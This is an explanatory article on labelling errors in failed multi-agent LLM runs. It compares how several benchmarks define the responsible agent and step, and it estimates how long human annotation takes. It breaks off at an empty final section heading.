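# Labelling errors in multi-agent LLM runs: why human annotation does not scale and what a larger benchmark needs

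## Multi-agent runs, their records and error labels

An LLM agent is a program that gives a large language model (LLM) instructions, a running history of its conversation and tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A multi-agent system is a team of these agents, with different roles, that work on one task by exchanging messages. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly this definition. According to the paper, people hope that a team can split a task into parts, run some of the parts at the same time, and spare each agent the clutter of the others' work. The six popular systems examined in the paper failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. They ran on models that have since been replaced by newer ones, and their failure rates are not directly comparable because the benchmarks differed.

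Repairing such a system requires finding where a failed run went wrong, usually by reading the record of the run. The reader then writes an error label, which identifies the agent, the step and the kind of mistake. These labels take a long time to make, and experts who make them separately often disagree.

### Turns and records

Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and instructs the others. In Microsoft's Magentic-One (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), the orchestrator starts by writing down the facts it has, the facts it needs to look up and a few educated guesses, then drafts a plan in ordinary language. It then works in a loop, answering five questions on each pass: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should go next, and what to tell that agent. It instructs four specialists: one browses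 the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. Once a running count of stalls passes two, the orchestrator leaves the loop, considers what may have gone wrong and rewrites the plan. At the end it reviews the whole transcript and gives an answer, or its best guess.

Developers still build teams this way. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes using one orchestrator per software project. The orchestrator opens a separate thread for each piece of work and coordinates the threads, but builds nothing itself.

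The research literature mostly assumes that agents take turns. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) models a run as an alternating sequence of states and actions, *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on, up to a final state, with exactly one agent acting at each time step. This record is called the trajectory, or trace, and each action in it is a step. Turn-taking is a simplification, since threads like Groth's can run side by side, and a log then needs some rule for putting their actions into a single order.

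How much a trajectory contains depends on who set up the logging. TraceElephant, the dataset of failed runs that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, is among the more detailed. For every step, it stores the step number, the agent's name, its full input and output, and any tool call with its result. For the run as a whole, it stores the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the design of the system. Many logs keep only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures logged this way and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably work out what had gone wrong. They were arguing for their own richer format, but the problem is real, because an agent can produce a bad result by making a mistake or by faithfully following a bad instruction, and a reader cannot tell which without seeing the instruction.

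Datasets also differ in how finely they divide a run into steps. In TraceElephant, a step is one action by one agent. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a step is one entry in OpenTelemetry, a standard logging format. In one travel-planning run from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a single agent output takes up steps 73 to 77 because it contains several tool calls and each call gets its own number. "Five steps from the error" can therefore mean five exchanges between agents in one dataset and a single message in another.

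### A run that fails quietly

The following run is invented. The task is to give a company's headcount for 2023, and the correct answer is 4,600.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Orchestrator | Tells the searcher: "search the news for the headcount" |
| 1 | Searcher | Opens an article from 2022 |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports the article's figure, 4,100, as the 2023 figure |
| 3 | Checker | Told to verify the year, approves without opening the source |
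| 4 | Orchestrator | Answers 4,100 |

A benchmark would compare 4,100 with 4,600 and record a fail. Many benchmarks do little more than this. Fourney and colleagues mention an exact match with the desired answer as one simple way to score a task. The run does not crash, and no tool returns an error. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty real runs also often finish without any hard error signal.

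The wrong number reaches the user at step 4, but that is a poor place to start repairs because the orchestrator only passed on what its team had approved. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the place where a failure shows the "final failure symptom", to distinguish it from the step responsible. A developer might fix several things earlier in the run. The instruction at step 0 left out the year, so the developer could rewrite the orchestrator's prompt. Alternatively, they could make the searcher quote the date of every source, or make the checker open the page before it approves anything. These changes affect different parts of the system, and the run is marked "fail" whichever one is needed.

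Averaging over many tasks does not help with this. Fourney and colleagues reported that Magentic-One completed 38% of GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, but a developer could not tell from that score whether to work on the browsing agent or the planner. To give more detail, some benchmarks check a list of requirements as well as the final result. Zhang and colleagues object that a person still has to connect each of these extra scores to a component by hand. The headcount run supports their objection, because a separate score for "figure is from the right year" would be zero and would not rule out any of the candidate repairs.

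### What a label can record

The coarsest common label is a failure category for the whole run. MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in how the designers specified the task and the roles, misalignment between agents, and faults in verification. An annotator decides whether each mode occurs in the run, so one run can have several. The headcount run would get "no or incomplete verification", and an annotator might add "disobey task specification", since the searcher delivered a figure for the wrong year. Categories are most useful across many runs. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST's collection has grown to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. From counts on that scale, a developer can see whether, say, a design is chronically weak at checking. For a single run, a category narrows the search for the error, but the reader still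 has to find it.

The other two labels name the responsible agent and the responsible step. An annotator who blames the misreported year would write "searcher, step 2". Another could defend "orchestrator, step 0" or "checker, step 3", and which of them is right depends on the rule they have adopted. The usual target is the decisive error, roughly a mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. If one agent acts at each step, the step label also identifies an agent. A separate agent label still adds information in LongRCA Bench, because the annotators there may hold one role responsible for the failure and mark a step that a different role produced.

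Several datasets combine the study of error categories with the search for the agent and step at fault. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) treats these as two lines of research, which is a fair description of how the field developed. An entry in TRAIL gives an error's category, the log entry where it occurs, the evidence for it, a description, and a rating of its impact as low, medium or high. *ASCon* (2026) defines the label of a run as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and failure modes. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators marked 841 errors in 148 TRAIL traces, between five and six per trace, whereas Who&When, the hand-labelled dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues released, allows one agent and one step per run. In the headcount run, a TRAIL annotator could mark both the searcher and the checker, while a Who&When annotator would have to choose between them.

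Developers are the obvious users of error labels, which help them decide what to change. An approximate label is often enough for this, because anyone sent to step 3 of the headcount run will see step 2 on the way. Developers also use labels in aggregate. Cemri and colleagues compared the failure categories of ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, before and after changes to its roles and structure. The changes helped, with a reported gain of 15.6%, but many failures remained.

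Researchers use the same labels to train and test LLM judges, which are language models asked to read a trajectory and find the error. AgenTracer, for example, is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on trajectories with known agent and step labels. Approximate labels that are good enough for a developer become a problem when testing judges, because a doubtful label can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

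### Scoring a judge

Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a judge names exactly the labelled step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the labelled agent. If the label for the headcount run is "searcher, step 2" and a judge answers "searcher, step 1", the answer counts as correct for agent accuracy but not for step accuracy.

Models can be much better at naming the right agent than the right step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested current models on the runs in Who&When. On the longer runs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. On the shorter runs, which average nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy, at 52%. The scores on the longer runs are all multiples of 1/28, so there were apparently 28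 of these runs, and a single run changes a score by almost four points. That is far too little to explain the gap between agent and step accuracy, but it could affect how the models rank.

Both measures are hard to interpret without knowing how well guessing would do. Zhang, Yin and colleagues calculated that a random guess finds the erroneous step in 19% of the short runs in Who&When and 4% of the long ones. GPT-4o did worse than guessing on the short runs, scoring 12.5% when it read each run in one go, even though it was given the correct answer to the task. Guessing can also score well on agent accuracy, because some agents are blamed far more often than others. On LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that always naming the role most often at fault in each source of tasks yields 40.3%, compared with 51.1% for their best method.

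Exact step accuracy is also a harsh measure, because a developer can usually find an error from a few steps away. Some studies therefore allow a tolerance, counting a prediction as correct if it lies within a fixed number of steps of the label. The size of the tolerance can change which method looks better. On the long Who&When runs, GPT-4o came within one step of the label 12% of the time when it read the whole log at once and 15% when it went through the log step by step. Within five steps, the figures were 43% and 34%. Tolerance makes no sense on short runs, so Zhang, Yin and colleagues left their short runs out of the comparison. In the headcount run, a tolerance of two steps around step 2 would accept every possible answer. Even a tolerance of one would accept step 3, which puts the blame on the checker.

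### Comparing annotators

All of these scores take the key for granted. To find out how far it deserves that, one can have two people label the same runs separately and see how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, though, because two people who labelled at random would agree some of the time too. Chance-corrected agreement takes that part out. The best-known measure is Cohen's kappa:

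kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators name the same agent in 70% of runs. If there are four agents and each annotator blames them equally often, the annotators would agree in 25% of runs by chance. Then kappa = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60, meaning the annotators achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

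If there are only two agents and both annotators blame the orchestrator in 80% of runs, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.06. For step labels, kappa is close to the raw percentage, because two people would rarely pick the same step by chance in a run with a hundred steps.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger groups by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. Both require each annotator to put each item into exactly one category (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*), so they can be applied directly to labels that name a single agent. In a scheme like MAST, several failure modes can apply to one run, so measuring agreement requires a separate yes-or-no comparison for each mode or a different statistic.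 Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels.

The measures also define chance agreement a little differently. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha pools the labels of both. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal and agree on 17. Three definitions of chance agreement give coefficients of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so the choice hardly matters there. It matters more when one annotator habitually blames the orchestrator and the other never does. When annotators label steps, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between steps 2 and 3 the same as one between steps 2 and 90. Alpha has versions that weight disagreements by distance.

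## Defining which step counts as the error

Real runs can be much messier than the headcount run. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every point in 44 failed Magentic-One runs from Who&When where an agent failed to make progress towards a correct outcome. They counted 295 such points, almost seven per run. An annotator who may name only one point per run needs a rule for choosing it.

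Labelling the first mistake as the error works badly, because agents often make mistakes and then repair them. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied command-line coding agents and found that 71% of the successful runs in their collection contained at least one error that the agent got past. A useful rule has to separate the mistakes that caused a run to fail from those that did no lasting harm.

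### The decisive error

The usual starting point is the formal definition of a decisive error that Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave for Who&When.

Write τ for the trajectory of a run, *a*ₜ for the action at step *t*, and (*i*, *t*) for a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*. The outcome of the run is

Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed, and 0 if it succeeded

Now take a failed run and replace the mistaken action *a*ₜ with a correct one, *ã*ₜ. Everything before step *t* stays as it was, and the later actions change to fit. This replacement is the intervention, I, and it produces a modified trajectory, τ′:

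τ′ = I(τ; i, t)

The decisive-error indicator, Δ, compares the two outcomes:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

So Δ is 1 when correcting that one mistake turns the failure into a success. Several mistakes in a run can meet this condition, in which case the label goes to the earliest:

labelled (i, t) = the pair with the smallest t among all pairs with Δ(i, t) = 1

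If the orchestrator in the headcount run had written "search the news for the 2023 headcount" at step 0, the searcher would probably have opened an article from 2023, and the run would have ended with 4,600. A truthful report at step 2 would probably also have led to the right answer, as would a checker that opened the source at step 3. All three mistakes have Δ = 1, and the earliest is at step 0.

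That result depends on counting the vague instruction as a mistake. The formula applies only to actions that someone has already judged to be wrong. An annotator who thinks the instruction was good enough would start the list at step 2.

The description of the intervention is also difficult to interpret. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the actions after step *t* are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes every later action correct, so correcting the first mistake would rescue any solvable task, however trivial the mistake, and the decisive error would always be the first mistake. They can hardly mean this, since the paper distinguishes mistakes that cause failure from mistakes that don't.

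A more sensible assumption is that the agents carry on from the corrected action as they normally would. But then some failed runs have no decisive error. If a question needs the headcounts of two companies and two searchers each report a wrong figure, correcting only one figure still leaves the answer wrong, so neither mistake has Δ = 1, although both plainly matter.

The annotators' written guideline differed from the formula. Annotators had to choose the agent first, taking the one with the most serious mistake if several had erred, and then choose a mistaken step by that agent. The guideline allowed for "some subjectivity", and if no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to pick one. In the headcount run, the searcher's false statement about the year looks worse than a vague instruction, so an annotator following the guideline would probably choose step 2, whereas the formula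 gives step 0. The prompt for the LLM judges used another definition, the step at which the responsible agent *first* made a mistake, so a judge could follow its prompt perfectly and still not match the label.

### Checkers and faulty instructions

In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues define the failure step as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run fails. A mistake that another agent may still catch therefore does not qualify. In their example, an agent invents a fact at step *t*, and a verifier whose job is to detect such inventions misses it at step *t* + 2. The label goes to the verifier. In the headcount run, it goes to the checker at step 3.

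The formal definition doesn't quite give that answer. After step 3, the orchestrator could still have queried the date of the source, and LLM agents occasionally do this unprompted. If even one such continuation is feasible, failure is not yet inevitable, and the failure step moves to step 4, when the answer goes out. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering the agents' roles and labelling the step where an agent explicitly responsible for checking could have checked but didn't. This makes the definition usable, but the annotator has to decide whose job it was to check, and in a team with vague prompts there may be no clear answer.

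Zhang, Feng and colleagues treat checkers in nearly the opposite way. In LongRCA Bench, the root cause is the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error that is relevant to the failure and still unrepaired at the end. If a checker misses the error, the explanation can mention the miss, but the label stays with the step that introduced it. Under this rule, "checker, step 3" is the wrong label for the headcount run.

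Under the rules for faulty instructions, the label goes to the instruction if it already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out, but to the recipient's step if the recipient departs from the instruction or adds an error of its own. An omission from an instruction can also count as an error. In one software-repair run, the labelled step is an instruction that requests a new parser but doesn't ask for it to be connected to the function that needs it. In the headcount run, step 2 is probably the better label, because the searcher added a false claim that was not in the instruction, that 4,100 was the figure for 2023. Someone could still argue for step 0 on the precedent of the software-repair run.

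The Who&When guideline requires the labelled agent to have made the labelled step, but LongRCA Bench does not. In one LongRCA Bench run, the log lists step 133 under the computer terminal, but the message relays a report of success from the agent that had done the work, even though a required configuration file was missing. The annotators marked step 133 as the error but held the working agent responsible. Inferring the agent from the step would have blamed the terminal instead.

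Both treatments of checkers make sense for someone repairing a system. Chen and colleagues' labels point a developer to the safeguard that should have worked, while Zhang, Feng and colleagues' labels point to the source of the bad information. But pooling the datasets would train a judge on contradictory labels for the same kind of run. Labelling rules can differ even when two benchmarks describe their target in the same words. Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe the targets of both Who&When and their own benchmark as the "earliest decisive error", although the detailed rules differ.

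### Recovery and the point of no return

Barke and colleagues label the "critical failure". Of the failures that led to the bad outcome, it is the first one that the agents never recovered from. This definition changed both the step and the agent blamed in a Who&When run that they relabelled. The Who&When label is step 3, where the browsing agent cannot access the documents the task requires. Barke and colleagues observed that the orchestrator later worked around this by handing the job to the file-reading agent, which downloaded a PDF and then, at step 33, tried to open it at a path that did not exist. They chose step 33 as the critical failure.

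Both labels are consistent with the log. If the browsing agent had opened the documents at step 3, the team would not have needed the file-reading agent, so step 3 is a reasonable choice for the decisive error. It is not a critical failure, because the team worked around it. The later label has the advantage of showing a developer the bug that stopped the run after the fallback had worked, though a browsing agent that can't open documents probably needs attention too.

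Barke and colleagues also describe the critical failure as the first "unrecoverable" one, which is a stronger condition. The headcount team did not recover from the false figure at step 2, but it could have done so until the checker approved the figure at step 3. Requiring recovery to be impossible therefore moves the critical failure from step 2 to step 3.

Zhao and colleagues record three markers for each failed run instead of choosing a single step. The first is the decisive error, which they identify in hindsight as the error that determined the failure. The second is lock-in, the point after which they observe no successful recovery, though they note that this does not prove recovery was impossible. The third is the earliest observable sign that something is wrong, if there is one. Across 1,184 failed runs with a median length of 27 steps, half had reached the decisive error by step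 7, lock-in by about step 12 and an observable sign by about step 16.

In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a coding agent tries to move into a repository at step 2, and the command fails without any message. By step 6 the agent is committed to building a website in the wrong directory. It learns of the problem only at step 23, when Git reports that there is no repository there. A single label could record only one of these three steps. In the headcount run, the decisive error is at step 2 and lock-in is at step 3, with no observable sign. However, Zhao and colleagues studied agents working alone, so their markers do not determine which agent is responsible when one makes an error and another lets it through.

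In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) allow several steps to count as the error. Each label in their dataset, MP-Bench, is a set of pairs of a step and a reason for blaming it. Three annotators separately review every step, mark it as failure-inducing or not, and write down why and what the agent should have done instead. Steps marked by more annotators rank higher. For the headcount run, the set could contain step 0 (no year in the instruction), step 2 (wrong year in the report) and step 3 (source not opened).

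Ranking steps by votes preserves disagreements that other datasets settle by discussion. However, a single vote out of three may reflect either a legitimate view of how the task should have gone or the annotator's mistake, and the ranking does not distinguish between the two.

| Definition | Label for the headcount run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, formula | Step 0 | Earliest mistake whose correction would probably have saved the run |
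| Who&When, guideline | Step 2 | Most serious mistake |
| TraceElephant | Step 3 | The checker missed an error it was there to catch |
| LongRCA Bench | Step 2 | The searcher introduced the false year, and nobody repaired it |
| AgentRx | Step 2 | Earliest failure from which the team did not recover |
| *Failure as a Process* | Steps 2 and 3 | Decisive error, then lock-in |
| MP-Bench | Steps 0, 2 and 3 | Each step has its own reason |

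### Testing the counterfactual

Calling a step the decisive error is a counterfactual claim, one about what would have happened if that step had been different. The Who&When annotators made this judgement by following the agents' reasoning through the logs and visiting the web pages the agents had used. They did not restore the run and continue it from a corrected action, as some later experiments do. Reading is a good way to find out that a statement was false, but a much weaker way to work out what a team of agents would have done if it had been true.

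In the travel-planning run from LongRCA Bench, the step labelled as the error is a good place for a developer to look, but it does not satisfy the counterfactual condition in the Who&When formula. The accommodation agent misread nightly prices as totals for two nights and recorded five properties with this mistake, at steps 73 to 77. The label is step 73, the first of these, but the final plan used the property recorded at step 74. Correcting only step 73 would have left that property's price wrong, and the plan would still have cost at least $1,230 against a budget of $1,200. Even correcting all five prices might not have changed the recorded outcome, because the benchmark's evaluator had failed the plan on commonsense grounds and never ran its budget test.

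Which step counts as the error also depends on what the correct action would have been. Two analysts reading the same log, in an example from In and colleagues, blame different steps because they have different successful runs in mind. One expects the team to search the web first, while the other thinks it acceptable to start by writing code.

Even people who agree on the mistake can correct it differently. At step 2 of the headcount run, the searcher could have reported that the article was from 2022, leaving the orchestrator to order another search, or it could have found the right article itself and reported 4,600. The second correction practically solves the task, while the first only gives the team another chance. In the extreme case, replacing the orchestrator's last message with "4,600" would turn the failure into a success regardless of what happened before, so any annotator who accepts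 that message as a mistake must give it Δ = 1.

A workable definition would restrict the correction to something the agent could have known and done at that step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues specify only a "correct" action (their quotation marks). The ideal actions in MP-Bench at least show a reader which correction each annotator had in mind.

### Chance and cost

The formula treats the outcome of a corrected run as fixed. LLM agents usually choose their outputs partly at random, and websites and tools can behave differently from one attempt to the next, so the same correction can lead to success once and failure the next time. What a correction changes is the probability of success. A version of the indicator that allows for this would be

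effect of correcting step t = P(success | corrected action at t) − P(success | original action at t)

where P stands for probability and both terms start from the same history before step *t*. The second term is necessary because a failed run might have succeeded on another attempt with no correction at all. Someone would also have to decide how large an effect makes an error decisive.

The label can depend heavily on luck. Suppose, using invented numbers, that correcting step 0, 2 or 3 of the headcount run leads to success in 70%, 80% or 75% of continuations respectively. A researcher tries each correction once and labels the earliest step whose correction works as the error. The probability that the label is step 0 is 70%, step 2 is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, and step 3 is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 4.5%. In the remaining 1.5% of cases, no correction works and there is no label.

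Choosing the earliest step also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a longer run has ten harmless slips before the real error, and restarting from any of them succeeds 10% of the time whether or not the slip is corrected. If the researcher tries each correction once, the probability that at least one harmless slip looks decisive is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Repeating each test reduces the role of luck but requires many more continuations. Checking every step of a run with *T* steps, using *k* reruns for each, takes *T* × *k* continuations, and measuring the uncorrected runs for comparison takes as many again. Without the comparison runs, ten reruns per step means 50 continuations for the five-step headcount run and about 1,560 for an average LongRCA Bench run, which has 156 steps. If the continuations are as long as what remained of the original run, labelling one failure in that average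 run would generate roughly 120,000 new steps. The whole benchmark has 178,137 recorded steps and would need about 1.8 million continuations. A person or model would also have to write a plausible correction for every step.

Ten reruns also give an imprecise estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points, so a correction that raised the success rate from 40% to 60% could easily go unnoticed. A hundred reruns would reduce the standard error to five points but cost ten times as much.

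Chen and colleagues' idea of inevitability is easier to test, at least in principle. It requires no corrections, because a researcher can resume the original run after a given step and see whether it ever succeeds. Once failure becomes inevitable it stays inevitable, so the researcher can find that point by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, which takes about eight checkpoints in a run of 156 steps. This method doesn't work for decisive errors, because harmless steps can lie between them. However, reruns cannot prove that failure was inevitable. If ten out of ten reruns fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

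Chen and colleagues used replay to help an LLM judge choose between candidate errors, but they did not run the full test. They corrected the suspected step and watched only the next three steps. They found that many failures came from the design of the system, so even a good correction might not lead to success, and longer continuations added more randomness from later steps and tools. A three-step check can show that the agents behave better immediately after the correction, but the run might still have failed.

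## How people label a failed run, and how long it takes

Because replay is so expensive, hand-labelled datasets rely on people to read the logs and judge what went wrong. Each reading of a run typically takes 15 to 40 minutes. Much of the difference in cost between datasets comes from how many people read each run.

### Three rounds for Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts in AI agents label 184 logs. In the first round, the experts split the logs equally, and each read about 61 alone. For every log, the expert wrote down one agent, one step and a reason in plain language, and marked the label as certain or doubtful. Each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as doubtful.

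In the second round, the three experts discussed the doubtful labels until they all agreed. In the third, each expert checked a colleague's labels. When they found a discrepancy, they discussed the log again and relabelled it if necessary.

A label that the annotator was sure about therefore got one full reading and one check. The check is weaker than a second reading from scratch, because a checker who knows a colleague chose step 12 may look mainly for reasons to accept or reject that step.

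In the headcount run, an annotator who knows that the correct answer is 4,600 would trace the wrong figure, 4,100, to step 2, where the searcher reported it. To check whether that report was true, the annotator has to open the article and look at its date. The annotator then has to work out whether the searcher could have done better. If the news sites contained no figure for 2023, the searcher should have said so. If the figure was further down the same page, the searcher overlooked it, which is a different mistake and needs a different fix.

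The Who&When annotators made the same checks on real websites, using the browsing history. This is quick for a run with two web pages but slow for one with dozens. Web pages also change, so an annotator who visits weeks later may not see what the agent saw.

### Freelancers, students and authors

For MP-Bench, In and colleagues hired three annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Candidates first explained in an interview, in their own words, what failure attribution is and how they would label a log. They then labelled several test logs, which the researchers reviewed for correctness, consistency and clear reasoning. The three who passed had five, seven and more than ten years of experience in AI.

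The freelancers had more to do than the Who&When experts, since each of them had to judge every step of every log. If an agent repeated a mistake, they had to mark every repetition. Some logs came without the correct answer to the task, so the annotator had to work it out before explaining why the agents had failed.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues used a much larger group for LongRCA Bench, made up of 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. The students first calibrated on 100 runs, which improved how they navigated a long history, traced an error back and recorded their evidence. The definition of the error and the rules for hard cases stayed the same throughout. In the main stage, each student received the task, the complete history and the benchmark evaluator's verdict. To help them navigate, they also had summaries of the recorded activity that a language model had written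 without any judgement about the cause.

A label counted only if the student supported it with evidence from the original log. Where several students had labelled a run and disagreed, two experts decided. A final round of quality control covered every run, including those from the calibration stage. The researchers dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs because the label was invalid, the evidence was too thin or the case remained ambiguous.

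Researchers can also label the runs themselves, as Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) did for coding agents in *CodeTracer*. Each of them took a set of tasks and read all the runs on those tasks, which came from 15 combinations of model and agent software. They had the reference solution and could check doubtful cases in the original computing environment. For a failed run, they started at the failing test, found the step that had produced the error, and traced back through the decisions that had led to it until they reached steps without errors or a cause outside the agent's decisions.

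This is efficient because the annotator learns each task once and then reads many attempts at it. It suits programming particularly well because a failing test usually gives some indication of what is broken, whereas a wrong answer of 4,100 gives an annotator very little to start from.

### Hours per run

| Dataset | Annotators | Separate readings per run | Time per reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
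| Who&When | 3 experts | 1, followed by discussion and checks | About 27 minutes, perhaps including the checks | 84.3 hours |
| MP-Bench | 3 freelancers | 3 | 31 minutes for hand-built systems, 14 for generated ones | About 346 hours |
| LongRCA Bench | 22 students | Mostly 1 | Typically 30–40 minutes | Roughly 780 hours for the main stage, estimated at 35 minutes per label |

The three Who&When annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a total of 84.3 hours for 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. It is unclear whether these hours cover only the first round or also the discussions and cross-checks. The MP-Bench times suggest that they may cover more than the first round, because at MP-Bench's rates one person would need about 59 hours to read the 126 short logs and 58 Magentic-One logs in Who&When, even with a verdict on every step.

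*CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure. It reports that the Who&When annotators spent "over 30 expert hours" on fewer than 200 runs, and later gives the figure simply as 30 hours. That is about what one of the three annotators spent, and the real total is nearly three times as high. Thirty hours would mean about ten minutes per log, and anyone who budgeted for a new dataset at that rate would run out of money about a third of the way through.

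The MP-Bench labelling times are the clearest of the three. The 169 runs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, averaged 33 steps and took each annotator 31 minutes per run. The other 120 runs came from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and averaged eight steps and 14 minutes. Each of the three annotators spent about 115 hours in total, for a combined average of 72 minutes of expert time per run.

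For LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues report a typical time of 35 minutes per label but no total. At that pace, the 1,343 usable labels from the main stage, which covered 1,041 runs, would have taken about 780 hours. The calibration stage, with roughly three labels per run, would add another 175 hours. These estimates don't include the experts' time.

### What takes the time

Longer runs take longer to label, though not in proportion. In MP-Bench, the Magentic-One runs averaged 25 more steps than the CaptainAgent runs and took 17 minutes longer to label. If length explains the whole difference, each step adds about 40 seconds to a base of about nine minutes per run. By this rough estimate, a run of 156 steps, the average in LongRCA Bench, would take almost two hours. Two averages from two different systems are weak evidence for such a rule, however.

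The students typically needed 30 to 40 minutes. Their task was easier in one respect, since they had to find a single step rather than judge every one. They also had the summaries, and a step in their logs may contain less than a step in MP-Bench.

Even so, the students can hardly have read everything. The average LongRCA Bench history contains about 182,000 characters. At six characters per word, that is around 30,000 words, or two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The software-repair runs average 450,000 characters, which would take five hours. The students must have skimmed and searched. This is a good way to find an error, but the label is supposed to mark the earliest decisive error, and an annotator can't be sure of that without ruling out everything before it.

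The number of steps is only a rough guide to the amount of text. In LongRCA Bench, the 177 runs from a web-browsing benchmark average 59 steps and 131,000 characters, while the 108 runs from a benchmark of service tasks average 55 steps but only 23,000 characters. The content of web pages probably accounts for much of the difference, and an annotator has to look through at least some of it to find out what an agent overlooked. Yu and colleagues found that 17% of the logs in Who&When exceed 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words of English.

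Zhang, Yin and colleagues ran Magentic-One on only 30 randomly sampled GAIA questions because the system's long logs were too complex to annotate. The 27-minute average therefore comes from a collection with relatively few of the runs that take longest to label. More than two thirds of its logs have ten steps or fewer.

Annotators also need specialist knowledge. In the travel-planning run where an agent mistook nightly prices for two-night totals, the search results did not show which they were, so the annotator had to know that prices in that benchmark are always per night. Without that knowledge, "$317 for 2 nights" would look correct. Coding runs require someone who can read a proposed fix and tell whether it would work. Deshpande and colleagues chose four annotators with experience of software engineering and log debugging for TRAIL, and the other datasets also relied on people with a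 technical background. Cheap general-purpose crowdsourcing probably won't work for most of this labelling.

A run can also contain several errors. In TRAIL, 575 of the 1,987 log entries have at least one. To pick out the most serious error, an annotator must trace what each one led to and compare the results. Zhang, Yin and colleagues say the differences in severity can be subtle and even subjective. Even an annotator who understands a run completely may therefore need time to decide on the label.

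### Logs that leave out the inputs

Chen and colleagues judged at least 21% of the Who&When failures, about 39 runs, impossible to attribute reliably. The logs of these runs lack the necessary evidence, so spending more time on them does not help.

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote, sometimes including parts of their reasoning and descriptions of their tool calls. They do not contain the instructions that defined each agent's role, which part of the conversation each agent could see, or what the software inserted into an agent's next prompt. In a hypothetical version of the headcount run, the orchestrator asks for the 2023 figure, but the software shortens the message and drops the year before passing it on. A log of outputs would show a clear request followed by a searcher that appeared to ignore it, so an annotator would blame the searcher even though it never received the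 year.

In one example from Who&When, Chen and colleagues could not tell which step caused the failure until they reran the original system to recover the missing inputs.

All 184 logs still have a label, because the guideline required one. If Chen and colleagues are right about the 21%, several dozen of these labels are partly guesswork, and the labels don't show which ones. The annotators could not recover unsaved prompts, however carefully they read the logs.

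Chen and colleagues also measured how much the missing information helps an LLM judge. They removed parts of the complete records in TraceElephant and asked a GPT-4o judge, which could look up individual steps, to find the labelled error.

| Information available to the judge | Step accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Without metadata (agents' prompts and tools, system design) | 0.23 | 0.57 |
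| Without the inputs to each step | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Without either | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The paper's headline claim that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76% refers to the relative gain from 0.17 to 0.30. A simpler judge that read the entire record at once improved by almost the same amount, from 0.16 to 0.28. Removing the inputs reduced accuracy more than removing the metadata, and accuracy fell more for naming the step than for naming the agent.

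The experiment tested a language model against labels that people had made from the full traces, so it can't show how many labels human annotators would change if they couldn't see the inputs. It does support the more general point that the inputs hold much of the evidence for choosing one step over another.

Saving the inputs is easy while a system is running. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and the language model, which stored every request and response without changing the agents' code. Recovering the inputs later requires a new run, which may go differently. However, complete logs give annotators more to read, because an agent's input often repeats much of the conversation.

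### From hundreds of runs to thousands

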